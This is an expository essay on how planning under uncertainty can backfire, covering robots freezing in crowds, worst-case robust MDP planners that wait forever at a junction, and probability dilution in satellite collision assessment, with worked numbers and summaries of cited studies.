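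A planner can also leave too little room around people. In the simulated factory of *EvoPlan* (2026), a robot kept about a metre from the nearest person when there were 10 pedestrians, and it had no collisions. When the crowd left no path outside people's personal space, the robot passed closer to people to keep moving. With 50 pedestrians it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run, even though there was only one person per 24 square metres. Stopping more readily might have prevented some of these collisions, but pedestrians may learn to exploit a robot that always gives way.

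### Freezing in later planners

In 2020, Sathyamoorthy and colleagues published Frozone, a method for reducing freezing by making a robot's movements friendlier to pedestrians. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) reports that Frozone was tested only at densities up to 0.1 people per square metre, which is far less crowded than the Caltech cafeteria.

Zhang and colleagues simulated much denser crowds, with up to 21 pedestrians in an arena 3 metres square. One of the planners they tested, ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), chooses velocities on the assumption that everyone shares the work of avoiding collisions. They gave ORCA the exact position and velocity of every pedestrian. It still froze more as the crowd grew, and the share of runs in which it reached the goal without a collision fell from 95% with 11 pedestrians to 75% with 21. This shows that freezing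 can get worse without any sensor error, although ORCA had only the pedestrians' current positions and velocities, not Trautman's perfect forecast.

The paper's own planner, which learned by trial and error, had a success rate that fell only from 96% to 86%. Its training penalized it for coming close to people, but the penalty per person shrank as the crowd around it became denser. A version with a constant penalty succeeded in 80% of runs with 21 pedestrians. Less caution about each person therefore led to more successful runs without collisions, at least among simulated pedestrians who follow fixed rules. *HiCrowd* (2026) also reduced freezing, by having the robot follow the flow of people through the crowd.

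How far ahead a robot predicts can also affect whether it freezes. The planner in Xue, Zhang and colleagues' *Proactive Local-Minima-Free Robot Navigation* (2026) predicts the area each person could reach over the next 4 seconds and treats it as an obstacle. A longer forecast could make the robot so cautious that it freezes, while a shorter one might leave it too little time to react. When a predicted area overlaps a wall, it can close off a passage and leave the robot stuck where the two meet. The planner deals with this by merging nearby obstacles into one shape and choosing a direction round it. Its predictions don't include people's reactions to the robot, which the paper leaves for future work.

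Many robots have a safety filter, which checks each command and changes it as little as possible to prevent a collision. This filter can freeze a robot even without a crowd. If an obstacle is directly ahead, the filter removes the forward motion but has no basis for choosing left or right, so the robot is safe but stuck. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *BIG-CBF* that if only the filter adds a margin for uncertainty, the planner can keep choosing gaps that the filter blocks. A designer can cause this by inflating the uncertainty in one part of the software, even if each part is reasonable on its own.

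The proposed solution is to use the same sources of uncertainty in both places. The planner simulates six manoeuvres, including passing on either side and yielding, and penalizes those that leave the robot standing still. In a comparison covering 3,600 simulated episodes, it completed 99.78% of its tasks. A real robot completed all 15 runs without touching anything.

### Staying on known ground

A robot can freeze even when nobody else is around. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) describes an agent on a small grid. One side of the grid is explored, and the agent's goal is somewhere on the unexplored side. The planner adds a penalty for uncertainty to every unexplored cell. If the penalty is slightly too high, the agent keeps moving and replanning inside the explored area but never leaves it. Howard calls this exploration paralysis.

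Suppose that reaching the goal is worth 20 points and that the agent has to cross four unexplored cells, losing 1 point plus the penalty for each. With a penalty of 3 points, it would lose 16 points by crossing, so it goes. With a penalty of 5, it would lose 24, so it stays. It will stay indefinitely, because it can only find out that the cells are harmless by entering them. Waiting gives it no new information, unlike in a crowd, where waiting gives people time to move and the robot time to measure their positions again.

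Howard presents this as an illustration, and it doesn't show how often real robots freeze. He accepts that hesitation is reasonable when the unexplored area contains a credible threat. To prevent needless freezing, he suggests calibrating the penalty, rewarding the agent for gaining information, and making it commit to a step once it has decided to cross.

### When freezing does harm

A robot that waits for a cafeteria to clear usually loses only time. If it is carrying plates, a minute's delay is much better than even a small chance of knocking somebody over. Although the planner that waited for the crowd to thin was useless at lunchtime, it was probably behaving sensibly by the standard of total harm.

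The same delay can be dangerous when someone needs the robot to arrive. Howard counts time lost on the way to an injured person as harm, even if the robot never touches anyone. Zhang and colleagues mention that a hospital corridor can hold two people per square metre during a shift change. A robot carrying clean sheets can wait for the corridor to empty, but one carrying blood for an urgent transfusion may not be able to.

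Where the robot stops also matters. People can walk round a small robot in the middle of a dining hall. Trautman found, though, that a completely motionless one confused them because they couldn't tell whether it was off or waiting for them. A robot that stops in a fire exit may block the only way out, and a stalled robotaxi can hold up an ambulance.

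## When does planning for the worst case lead to a worse outcome?

Howard's agent stayed on explored ground because its planner set too high a penalty for entering unexplored cells. A robust MDP has no such penalty, but planning for the worst case can also make an agent stand still forever, with a result several times worse than if it had trusted the best estimate.

### The worst-case equation

An ordinary MDP planner works out a value V for each state, which is the expected cost from that state onwards if the agent acts as well as possible. If action *a* in state *s* costs *c*(*s*, *a*) and leads to each next state *s*′ with probability *p*(*s*′), the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

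V(*s*) = min over *a* of [*c*(*s*, *a*) + γ × Σ *p*(*s*′) V(*s*′)]

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later costs count for less. A robust MDP replaces the single *p* with an ambiguity set P(*s*, *a*), which contains all the probabilities that might be true, and the planner assumes the most expensive member of that set:

V(*s*) = min over *a* of max over *p* in P(*s*, *a*) of [*c*(*s*, *a*) + γ × Σ *p*(*s*′) V(*s*′)]

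Many papers use rewards instead of costs, which swaps "min" and "max". In the theory, the inner choice is usually the move of an imaginary opponent called nature.

*Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) addresses the problem that the best policy for an ordinary MDP can be very sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities, which are often poorly estimated in practice. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) proves that the main results for ordinary MDPs carry over to robust ones if the ambiguity set is rectangular, which roughly means that the probabilities for each state can take their worst values regardless of the probabilities for other states.

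To solve the equation, the planner guesses a value for every state, puts the guesses into the right-hand side and repeats the calculation with the results. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so if γ is 0.95, the error at least halves every 14 passes. The ordinary equation converges at the same rate. An earlier paper by Nilim and El Ghaoui, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), concludes that robustness comes at "practically no extra computing cost". Any drawback of planning for the worst case is therefore in how the agent behaves.

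### Waiting at a junction

Suppose an automated car is waiting to cross a junction. Each step of waiting carries a penalty of 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95, so waiting forever carries a total discounted penalty of 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 2. The true probability of a collision when crossing is 0.005, and the penalty for a collision is 100, so the expected penalty for crossing is 0.5. An ordinary planner with the right probability estimate therefore crosses at once.

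Now give the planner an ambiguity set in which the collision probability could be as high as *q*. The robust equation becomes

V = min(0.1 + 0.95V, 100*q*)

The car crosses if *q* is below 0.02, because crossing still has the lower cost. If *q* is above 0.02, it waits, and since nothing has changed at the next step, it keeps waiting and never crosses. The true cost of never crossing is 2, four times the cost of crossing.

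The ambiguity set only has to reach slightly more than four times the true probability for this to happen. If three teams each doubled the estimated risk, as in the earlier braking example, they would put *q* at 0.04.

If the true probability is 0.03, the robust car is right to wait, because crossing has an expected loss of 3, which is 1 more than waiting. But suppose the designer thinks the probability is either 0.005 or 0.03. Waiting is then better on average only if the higher figure is more than 60% likely to be the true one. The robust planner waits even if the designer gives the higher figure only a 1% chance, because an ambiguity set specifies which probabilities are possible but not how likely each one is.

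The result also depends on the discount factor γ, which may be chosen for reasons that have little to do with safety. If γ is 0.99, the total penalty for waiting forever is 10, and the car crosses unless *q* exceeds 0.1. Designers have a computational reason to prefer a lower γ, since most solution methods slow down as γ approaches 1, but a lower γ also reduces the calculated penalty for waiting forever.

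### What the guarantee leaves out

A robust policy is attractive because it comes with a guarantee. If the ambiguity set has a 95% chance of containing the true probabilities, there is at least a 95% chance that the policy's true expected cost is no higher than the planner's worst-case figure. For the waiting car, that figure is 2 and waiting does cost 2, so the guarantee holds even if another policy would have cost 0.5.

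It also covers only the costs that the designer has included. So far the example has assumed that a waiting car can't come to any harm. Suppose instead that at each step there is a 0.0002 chance that another vehicle hits it from behind, which also costs 100 and ends the wait. If *h* is this probability, waiting for ever costs

(0.1 + 100*h*) ÷ (1 − 0.95 × (1 − *h*))

which is about 2.4. The table shows what a robust planner does at this junction under different assumptions.

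| Highest crossing risk assumed | Highest waiting risk assumed, per step | Worst-case cost of crossing | Worst-case cost of waiting | Decision | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | Cross | 0.5 |
| 0.025 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | Wait | 2.4 |
| 0.025 | 0.0002 | 2.5 | 2.4 | Wait | 2.4 |
| 0.025 | 0.001 | 2.5 | 3.9 | Cross | 0.5 |

In the second row, the planner inflates the risk of crossing fivefold and leaves out the risk of waiting. Its guarantee of a cost of at most 2.0 fails, because the true cost is 2.4. Adding the correct waiting risk in the third row makes the guarantee hold, but the car still waits. The car crosses only when the planner inflates both risks by the same factor.

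Even when both risks are inflated equally, the car goes back to waiting beyond a factor of about 15, because the penalty for lost time stays at 0.1 per step while the risks grow. An engineer who makes a model "more robust" is therefore choosing which dangers to exaggerate, and can easily forget the dangers of standing still.

### How large should the set be?

Designers often build the ambiguity set from data. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, describe a standard method that starts with the observed frequencies and includes every set of probabilities within a certain distance of them. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, and the limit is

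√((2 ÷ *n*) × ln(*S* × *A* × 2ˢ ÷ δ))

Here *n* is the number of recorded trials of the action in that state, *S* (also the exponent of 2) is the number of states, *A* is the number of actions, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails.

The junction has three states (waiting, across and crashed) and two actions. Suppose the designer has records of 1,000 crossings, five of which ended in a collision, and sets δ at 0.05. The limit is then 0.117. Moving probability from "across" to "crashed" changes both figures and so counts twice towards the limit. The worst case therefore adds half of the limit to the collision probability, raising it from 0.005 to 0.064. This makes the worst-case cost of crossing 6.4, so the car waits for ever.

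At the same collision rate, the designer would need about 15,300 recorded crossings before the car moved, or about 172,000 with a more detailed model of 100 states.

Most of this pessimism comes from the formula, not the data. An ordinary 95% upper limit for five collisions in 1,000 crossings is about 0.0105. With that limit, the expected loss from crossing is 1.05, and a planner would cross. The formula gives a much higher figure because its limit has to hold for every possible policy at once, although the car will follow only one.

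Petrik and Russell tried to remove the unnecessary protection with a Bayesian method. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing what the designer believed before seeing the data, and updates it using the data. The simpler version uses the smallest region around the average estimate that contains the true probabilities with the required confidence. The more refined version, RSVF ("robustification with sensible value functions"), protects only the values that matter for the policy the planner is likely to choose.

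The tests used simulated data, starting with one action that had five possible outcomes. At 95% confidence, a method with no excess caution should give too high a guarantee in about 5% of datasets. The standard sets and the simpler Bayesian ones did so in 0%, and RSVF did so in the intended 5%. In two problems with many states, however, none of the robust methods, including RSVF, ever gave too high a guarantee.

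An earlier version of the work, Russel and Petrik's *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018), reports that in a pest-control problem the RSVF bounds were almost twice as tight as the simpler Bayesian ones. It still found no violations, which it attributes partly to rectangularity and partly to the way the method combines guarantees across states.

These experiments measured how pessimistic the guarantees were, not how well the policies performed in use. A planner with a pessimistic forecast may still choose the right action. The Bayesian methods also need more computation and a sensible prior. For the junction, the designer could base the prior on records from similar junctions, but if this junction is unusually dangerous, the smaller set may leave out the true model.

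### Misfortunes that cannot happen together

Rectangularity has two main forms. In an (*s*, *a*)-rectangular set, nature picks the worst probabilities independently for each combination of state and action. In an *s*-rectangular set, it picks independently for each state but jointly for all the actions available there.

Either form can assume that bad events happen together when they can't. Suppose the road at the junction has two carriageways with a space to wait between them. It is rush hour in one direction, but the car doesn't know which. The probability of a collision is 0.015 when crossing the busy carriageway and 0.001 when crossing the quiet one. Whichever side is busy, the expected loss from the whole crossing is at most 1.6, so the car should go.

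A rectangular planner considers the worst case separately at the kerb and at the refuge. At the kerb it assumes that the near side is busy, and at the refuge it assumes that the far side is. It therefore plans for a rush hour in both directions at once, puts the cost of crossing at 2.9, and never leaves the kerb.

The assumption is pessimistic even when the errors really are independent. The planner prepares for every state to be as bad as its worst case at the same time. If each of ten states has a 5% chance of being that bad, the chance that all ten are is about 1 in 10 trillion.

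Researchers accept rectangularity because it makes the problem solvable. The Bellman equation deals with one state at a time, so it can't enforce a rule that links the kerb to the refuge. Without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case performance of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) describes the two forms of rectangularity as essentially the only structures that allow a general solution state by state.

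The *s*-rectangular form is the less conservative of the two, though *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes that it makes the associated problems harder. Speed is becoming less of an obstacle, since the algorithms of Ho and colleagues often take only a logarithmic factor longer than solving an ordinary MDP. Another drawback is that the best policy may have to choose actions at random, which would be hard to justify to a regulator when a car is deciding whether to cross.

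Standard robust planning also leaves out learning. In an example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a reward and the other never does, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it can't use its memory, the best it can do in the worst case is to choose at random every time. If it can remember the first result, it gets the reward every time after that. With γ at 0.95, memory raises the guaranteed value from 4.9 to 9.3, out of a possible 9.7. A car at a junction could similarly learn by watching other vehicles cross, but the robust equation doesn't use those observations unless someone rebuilds the ambiguity set.

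### How robust policies do when the worst does not happen

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, tested robust policies on a simulated medical problem. A doctor chooses a low, medium or high drug dose for a patient who moves between five states of health and may die. Each period the patient is alive earns 10 points on the low dose, 8 on the medium and 6 on the high. They scaled the scores so that the ordinary policy got 100 when the estimated probabilities were exactly right.

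They compared an *s*-rectangular robust policy with one calculated by assuming that the probabilities depended on a few shared factors, such as genetics. The averages in the table come from 10,000 random sets of probabilities. The first column shows the furthest any probability could be from its estimate.

| Largest error in a probability | Worst case, ordinary policy | Worst case, *s*-rectangular policy | Average, *s*-rectangular policy | Average, shared-factor policy |
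|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45.8 | 52.1 | 74.5 | 82.1 |
| 0.07 | 37.4 | 44.4 | 70.1 | 76.6 |
| 0.09 | 31.5 | 38.7 | 64.9 | 73.8 |

The *s*-rectangular policy raised the worst case by about 6 or 7 points, as intended, but its average was 6 to 9 points below the shared-factor policy's. The errors behind these averages were independent, which should have favored the *s*-rectangular policy. When the estimates were exactly right, the *s*-rectangular policy scored between 89.6 and 91.5.

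With errors of up to 0.05, the shared-factor policy scored the same as the ordinary one, both under the estimated probabilities and in the worst case for its own set. The two were probably the same policy. If so, the gap between 74.5 and 82.1 is how much robustness worsened the average score.

These scores combine survival with the burden of treatment, so they don't show which policy would kill fewer patients. A policy that prescribes heavier doses might score lower and still keep more people alive.

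In their other test, Goyal and Grand-Clement examined when to repair a machine. With errors of up to 0.09, the *s*-rectangular policy gained 1.2 points in the worst case and lost 2.2 when the estimates were right. The shared-factor policy was identical to the ordinary one throughout, and they suggest that robustness may have been unnecessary there.

### Testing caution against the truth

The most direct test of how much robustness to use is in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (Blesch and Eisenhauer, 2021), which adapts a well-known economic model based on Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses. Each month the manager either carries out basic maintenance, which costs more as the mileage rises, or pays a fixed price for a new engine. The manager doesn't know how far the buses will travel and has to estimate it from past mileage readings.

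The robust rules used ambiguity sets with a confidence level between 0 and 1. At 0, a rule treats the estimate as exact, and at 1, it guards against every possible pattern of use.

Surprisingly, the robust rule led the manager to replace engines later, because it assumed heavier use. For a bus with 75,000 miles on its engine, the manager chose basic maintenance 25% of the time under the ordinary rule and 43% of the time under a robust rule at the 0.95 confidence level. Blesch and Eisenhauer explain that the maintenance bill depends on the mileage at the start of the month, so a month of heavy driving makes it more attractive to keep the old engine. The model also includes only financial costs, so if worn engines put passengers in danger, the rule would ignore that danger at any confidence level.

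When the buses' true mileage followed the worst case for the 0.95 level, the ordinary rule did about 14% worse than predicted. But the ordinary rule did better than the 0.95 rule unless their true mileage was at least as bad as the worst case for the 0.5 level.

Blesch and Eisenhauer then tested the rules on a wide range of possible truths. For each true pattern of use, they drew 100 samples of 55 monthly readings, built a rule from each sample at every confidence level from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and simulated what the rules would cost. The best level depended on how they judged the results:

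| Standard | Best confidence level |
|---|---|
| Best result under the least favourable truth | 0.36 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 0.1 |
| Best average, with all truths equally likely | 0 |

Regret here is the gap between a rule's result and the best result that someone who knew the truth could get. The ordinary rule came last by the first standard, so some robustness protected against bad cases. But even by that standard, a level of 0.36 did better than the 0.95 that a statistician might choose out of habit.

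One reason may be that every mileage band had the same true pattern of use, while the robust rules assumed that each band could have its own worst case. The exact levels apply only to this problem. Blesch and Eisenhauer also raised the costs above Rust's original estimates to make mileage matter more. Few fleet managers would consider every pattern of use equally likely.

### Linking the uncertainties

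If rectangularity causes much of the excess caution, one remedy is to include in the model which errors occur together. In Goyal and Grand-Clement's shared-factor model, every transition probability is a fixed mixture of a few factors. The worst case can use the worst version of each factor, but it must use the same version everywhere. At the two-carriageway junction, the direction of the rush hour would be one such factor, so the planner would not plan for both sides being busy at once.

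The model remains quick to solve, and its best policy never needs to choose at random. But the designer has to know or estimate the factors, and they must vary independently. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, point out that factors in health care often don't vary independently, and that their effects may not combine in simple mixtures. If the designer links two risks that are separate, the model may exclude a disaster that could happen.

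Wang and Si describe a 2025 method by Li and others that can find the true worst case for a given policy without assuming rectangularity, though it takes a great deal of computing. They also describe work by Kumar and others on a narrower family of linked sets, for which one version of the same calculation is fast. These results reduce the need to assume rectangularity for convenience, but the designer still has to decide which links are real.

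### Comparing policies under the same conditions

A planner can also judge policies by regret, which *Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2015) contrasts with the usual worst-case approach. Suppose the collision probability at the original junction, where waiting is harmless, could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.03. If the car crosses, its largest regret is 1, because at 0.03 its expected loss is 3 and waiting would have lost 2. If it waits forever, its largest regret is 1.9, because at 0.001 it loses 2 and crossing would have had an expected loss of 0.1. A planner that minimizes its largest regret and has to pick one of the two therefore crosses, whereas the ordinary robust planner waits.

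The planner that minimizes regret is still cautious, since it would also wait if the upper limit on the risk were above 0.039. But it doesn't minimize the worst case, because it accepts a possible loss of 3 when it could have guaranteed 2. It also needs a sensible lower limit on the risk, which the ordinary robust planner ignores.

A related method, which Petrik and Russell cite from earlier work, uses "robust baseline regret", or regret measured against an existing policy (the baseline). The planner compares a new policy with the baseline under each set of probabilities it considers possible, and switches only if the new policy is at least as good under all of them. Bad luck that would affect both policies equally then largely cancels out.

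At the junction, the result depends entirely on the baseline. If the car currently crosses, switching to waiting could make things worse by 1.9, so it keeps crossing. If it currently waits, switching to crossing could make things worse by 1, so it keeps waiting. The method can protect a system that already works well, such as one with a long record of safe crossings, but it can't fix one that is already stuck waiting.

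### Learning which model is true

Wang and Si also studied agents that learn as they go. In their setting, nature picks the probabilities at the start and can't change them, and the agent aims to maximize its average reward over unlimited time. They proved that a learning policy is optimal in the worst case if its total regret grows more slowly than time under every possible model. Roughly, an agent that can find out which model is true doesn't need to plan for the worst one forever. The result doesn't require rectangularity.

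The long-run average can hide a terrible start, however, because early mistakes eventually stop affecting it. Wang and Si therefore designed a policy that starts with the best plan for the worst-case model and keeps testing whether that model fits what happens. If the model fails the test, the policy switches to learning. With this policy, the agent's total shortfall relative to the guaranteed average stays within a fixed limit, however long the agent runs.

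The proof that such learning policies exist assumes weak communication, which broadly means that the agent can recover from its mistakes. In one example without this assumption, every policy's shortfall grows at a steady rate. A fatal collision breaks the assumption, so a car can't safely learn the risk of a junction by crossing it until something goes wrong. It would have to learn from simulations, other drivers' crossings or the records of a whole fleet.

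## Can more uncertainty make a planner take more risk?

Adding a worse case to those a robust planner guards against never lowers its estimate of the danger. With a chance constraint, more uncertainty can lower a planner's estimate, an effect called probability dilution. If a designer spreads another object's possible positions over a wide enough area, the probability that the object is in the planner's path falls below the allowed limit, and the planner goes ahead.

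### Spreading the probability too thinly

Satellites give the simplest example, because two objects in orbit usually pass each other so fast that engineers can reduce the encounter to a flat plane. They combine the sizes of the two objects into one disc of radius R. Tracking data give an estimated miss distance *d*, with a standard deviation *s* in each direction across the plane. If the disc is small compared with *s*, the collision probability is roughly the probability density at the disc multiplied by the disc's area:

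(1 ÷ 2π*s*²) × exp(−*d*² ÷ 2*s*²) × πR² = (R² ÷ 2*s*²) × exp(−*d*² ÷ 2*s*²)

As *s* grows, the exponential rises because more of the probability reaches as far as the disc, but the fraction in front of it falls because the same total probability covers a larger area. Their product peaks when *s* is *d* ÷ √2 and then declines.

The table uses a combined radius of 20 metres and an estimated miss distance of 200 metres. The limit is 1 in 10,000, which operators commonly use to decide whether to move a satellite.

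| Standard deviation | Computed collision probability | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.00003 | No |
| 100 m | 0.0027 | Yes |
| 141 m | 0.0037 | Yes |
| 300 m | 0.0018 | Yes |
| 1,000 m | 0.0002 | Yes |
| 2,000 m | 0.00005 | No |

The operator would leave the satellite alone in both the top and bottom rows, but for different reasons. At 50 metres the tracking is good enough to show that a collision is very unlikely, while at 2,000 metres it is too poor to show much about the risk.

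Inflating uncertainty can therefore make a planner more or less careful, depending on the initial standard deviation. Doubling the standard deviation from 50 to 100 metres multiplies the computed risk by about 100, while doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000 metres cuts the risk to a quarter.

### What satellite operators noticed

*Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, 2019) describes how this appears to the NASA team that watches for close approaches. The team usually discovers a close approach about seven days ahead, when the position forecasts are poor and the computed probability of collision is low. As the forecasts improve, the probability rises to a peak and then normally falls sharply, because the objects are going to miss. If they were going to collide, it would keep rising towards 1.

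Operators typically have to commit to a manoeuvre about two days ahead, when forecasts may still be poor. Hejduk and colleagues compare this to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. The cars are unlikely to be side by side because the car park is large, not because there is any evidence that they are far apart.

In *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025) simulated how often the computed probability of a collision would be low when two objects were in fact going to collide. They generated 10,000 position estimates for two objects on course for a dead-centre hit, with a combined radius of 10 metres and a standard deviation of 100 metres. In 2% of cases the computed probability was below 1 in 10,000, so an operator using that limit would have done nothing. That is 200 times the rate an operator would expect if they took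 the limit to mean that they would miss 1 collision in 10,000.

The formula explains the 2%. For a dead-centre collision, exp(−*d*² ÷ 2*s*²) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the share of such collisions that an operator dismisses is

limit × 2*s*² ÷ R²

With a standard deviation of 300 metres, the share would be 18%. At about 707 metres or more, it would be 100%, because even an estimate of a direct hit would no longer reach the limit.

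Noise also tends to make the estimated miss distance too large. In Carpenter and colleagues' simulation, the true distance was zero, but the average estimate would have been about 125 metres. *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (2025) notes that the computed collision probability therefore tends to be too low, and more so as the covariance grows.

### The false confidence theorem

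*Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2019) argues that dilution is one case of a general problem. Suppose a method turns data into a smooth probability distribution for some unknown quantity, such as a satellite's position. The paper proves that for any probability below 100%, say 99.9%, there is some false statement to which the method will give at least that probability almost every time it is used.

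The proof uses a circle drawn round the satellite's true position. If the circle is small enough, it will contain less than 0.1% of the probability for almost any data, so the method will assign a probability of over 99.9% to the false statement that the satellite is outside it. In the satellite problem, the circle is the disc in which a collision happens, and poor tracking makes this disc small relative to the uncertainty.

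The difficulty comes from the rule that the probabilities of a collision and a miss must add up to 1. An analyst whose data barely support a collision has to report that a miss is nearly certain. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (Martin, 2019) explores measures of belief that drop this rule, so that poor data can leave little support for either outcome.

*the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the theorem, but several commenters give a good Bayesian reply, which is that the theorem is not paradoxical. Satellites are tiny and space is vast, so someone who knows nothing about two satellites should think a collision unlikely. One commenter compares the theorem to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole after the shot. Before the shot, anyone would have given a probability close to 1 that the bullet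 would land outside that circle.

Both sides can be right about the same encounters. Suppose the true miss positions in a million encounters are spread evenly over a circle 10 kilometres in radius. If the two objects in each encounter have a combined radius of 20 metres, about four encounters will be collisions. When the tracking error has a standard deviation of 150 metres, applying the 1-in-10,000 limit leads to about 2,000 manoeuvres, which prevent nearly all four collisions. When the standard deviation is 1,500 metres, the computed probability never exceeds 0.00009, which is below the limit, so no one manoeuvres and all four collisions happen.

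The probabilities in the second case are still calibrated. They average 4 in a million, which matches the actual collision rate. But every collision had a computed probability below the limit, and this worries Balch and colleagues. To prevent 95% of the collisions with such poor tracking, operators would have to move whenever the estimated miss distance was under about 3.7 kilometres, which would take more than 130,000 manoeuvres. The commenters recommend getting better data, and on these numbers they are right.

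Their reply doesn't justify inflating the uncertainty. Suppose the tracking is accurate to 150 metres, but a cautious engineer enters 1,500. The calculated collision probability is then low because of the inflated figure, not because of real ignorance. The alarm never goes off, and the four collisions happen even though the operator had data good enough to prevent them. The LessWrong post similarly notes that random pushes from a satellite's thrusters might turn a collision into a miss, but adding noise to the measurements doesn't move either satellite.

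The Bayesian reply also depends on the prior. The usual calculation treats every position as equally likely before the tracking data come in. Carpenter and colleagues instead used a prior confined to the region that operators search for close approaches, and found that the change usually made little difference. Treating all positions as equally likely is reasonable for unrelated objects in orbit, but it would be a poor assumption for a robot and a pedestrian heading for the same doorway.

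### Measures that do not dilute

A confidence distribution is one way to avoid dilution. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) proposed it for satellites in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, and Lee and Lee (2025) developed it further in *Overcoming Dilution of Collision Probability in Satellite Conjunction Analysis via Confidence Distribution*. The method supposes that the objects will only just touch, then calculates how often the tracking would give a miss distance at least as large as the one observed. The data are good evidence against a collision if this would hardly ever happen, and no evidence against one if it would nearly always happen.

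In the example with a 200-metre estimate, the answer is 0.06% when the standard deviation is 50 metres, 37% at 141 metres and 98% at 1,000 metres. It keeps rising as the data get worse, whereas the computed collision probability is only 0.02% when the standard deviation is 1,000 metres.

Lee and Lee trace this to the fact that a confidence distribution can assign positive confidence to a miss distance of exactly zero, which some statisticians have found paradoxical. In this example that confidence is exp(−*d*² ÷ 2*s*²), which approaches 1 as the noise grows. An ordinary probability distribution assigns no probability to that exact distance, so the probability it assigns to the disc can fall.

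Cunen and colleagues tested the two methods on objects that were barely going to collide, with a true distance of 1.99 and a combined radius of 2.00. They simulated 100,000 measurements at each noise level. As the noise increased, the Bayesian method gave higher probabilities of a miss. The confidence distribution gave more than 95% confidence in a miss only about 5% of the time, as it should.

Martin and colleagues object that confidence distributions can still give high confidence to some false statements. Lee and Lee reply that this doesn't matter if the method is reliable about whether the satellites will collide. Reliability on that question seems like the right standard for an operator.

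The larger problem is deciding how to act on the answer. A figure of 98% doesn't mean a collision is 98% likely. Carpenter and colleagues recommend a closely related measure, called a P-value, but warn that it is often between 10% and 50% several days ahead simply because the data can't yet rule out a collision. An operator who moved every time would use a lot of fuel avoiding objects that were going to miss.

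Researchers compared P-values with computed collision probabilities on test cases made from 19,317 recorded encounters, with one artificial hit and one artificial miss created from each. Decisions based on P-values distinguished hits from misses better. But half of the test cases were hits, whereas real collisions are so rare that even a low false-alarm rate would produce a great many needless manoeuvres for each collision prevented.

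Hejduk and colleagues estimated how many manoeuvres two other cautious rules would require. One, called Maximum Pc, shrinks the covariance until the computed probability peaks and uses that peak value. The other requires the 95% region for the object's position to stay clear of the disc. The counts below cover the encounters affected by dilution among about 11,000 events involving 12 NASA spacecraft in 2017 and 2018.

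| Time before closest approach | Ordinary probability | Maximum Pc | 95% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 33 | 75 | 335 |
| 2 days | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 3 days | 59 | 111 | 378 |

They recommended keeping the ordinary probability, even when it is diluted. They argued partly that about 95% of the debris large enough to destroy a satellite is too small to track, so operators already accept most of the risk. That argument is weak, because being unable to prevent some collisions is no reason to ignore the preventable ones. Their stronger argument is that manoeuvres also do harm. Thrusters can stick, and a satellite may collect no useful data until it returns to its normal orbit. With ten times as many manoeuvres, these harms could easily outweigh the benefit of preventing collisions.

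Maximum Pc is a less demanding compromise, and some commercial software now offers it. According to Satcat's *Pc Dilution*, its tool identifies high-uncertainty encounters and reports maximum Pc alongside the ordinary figure.

### A robot in a crowded corridor

Serfling and colleagues ran one of the few tests of whether the same thing happens to a robot among people, using simulations. The robot had to travel 36 metres along a featureless corridor 6 metres wide, at up to 1 metre per second. In the densest scene, nine pedestrians crossed the corridor and nine walked along it. The pedestrians treated the robot like any other obstacle. The robot's planner looked 2 seconds ahead, simulated 400 possible paths at a time, and scored them partly by computed collision risk.

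Serfling and colleagues made the uncertainty too small or too large in the forecasts of where pedestrians would go and in the robot's estimate of its own position. They ran each setting at least 100 times. "Success" in the table means reaching the goal, and "time in collision" is the share of time steps at which the robot was too close to somebody. The last row shows the software's default settings.

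| Pedestrian forecasts | Robot's own position | Success | Travel time | Computed risk | Time in collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated | Overconfident | 95.4% | 56.9 s | 1.59% | 4.1% |
| Inflated | Inflated | 67.3% | 47.1 s | 0.76% | 4.8% |
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 87.7% | 47.3 s | 0.09% | 4.8% |
| Overconfident | Inflated | 47.3% | 46.7 s | 0.04% | 5.3% |
| Default | Default | 78.0% | 48.2 s | Not given | 4.2% |

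The robot was slow but usually arrived when the uncertainty in its pedestrian forecasts was inflated and the uncertainty about its own position was low. When Serfling and colleagues inflated the position uncertainty too, the success rate fell by 28 percentage points. The robot's average speed rose from 0.72 to 0.80 metres per second, and its computed risk halved. They conclude that inflating both uncertainties spread the probability so thinly that the planner rated a dangerous corridor as safe.

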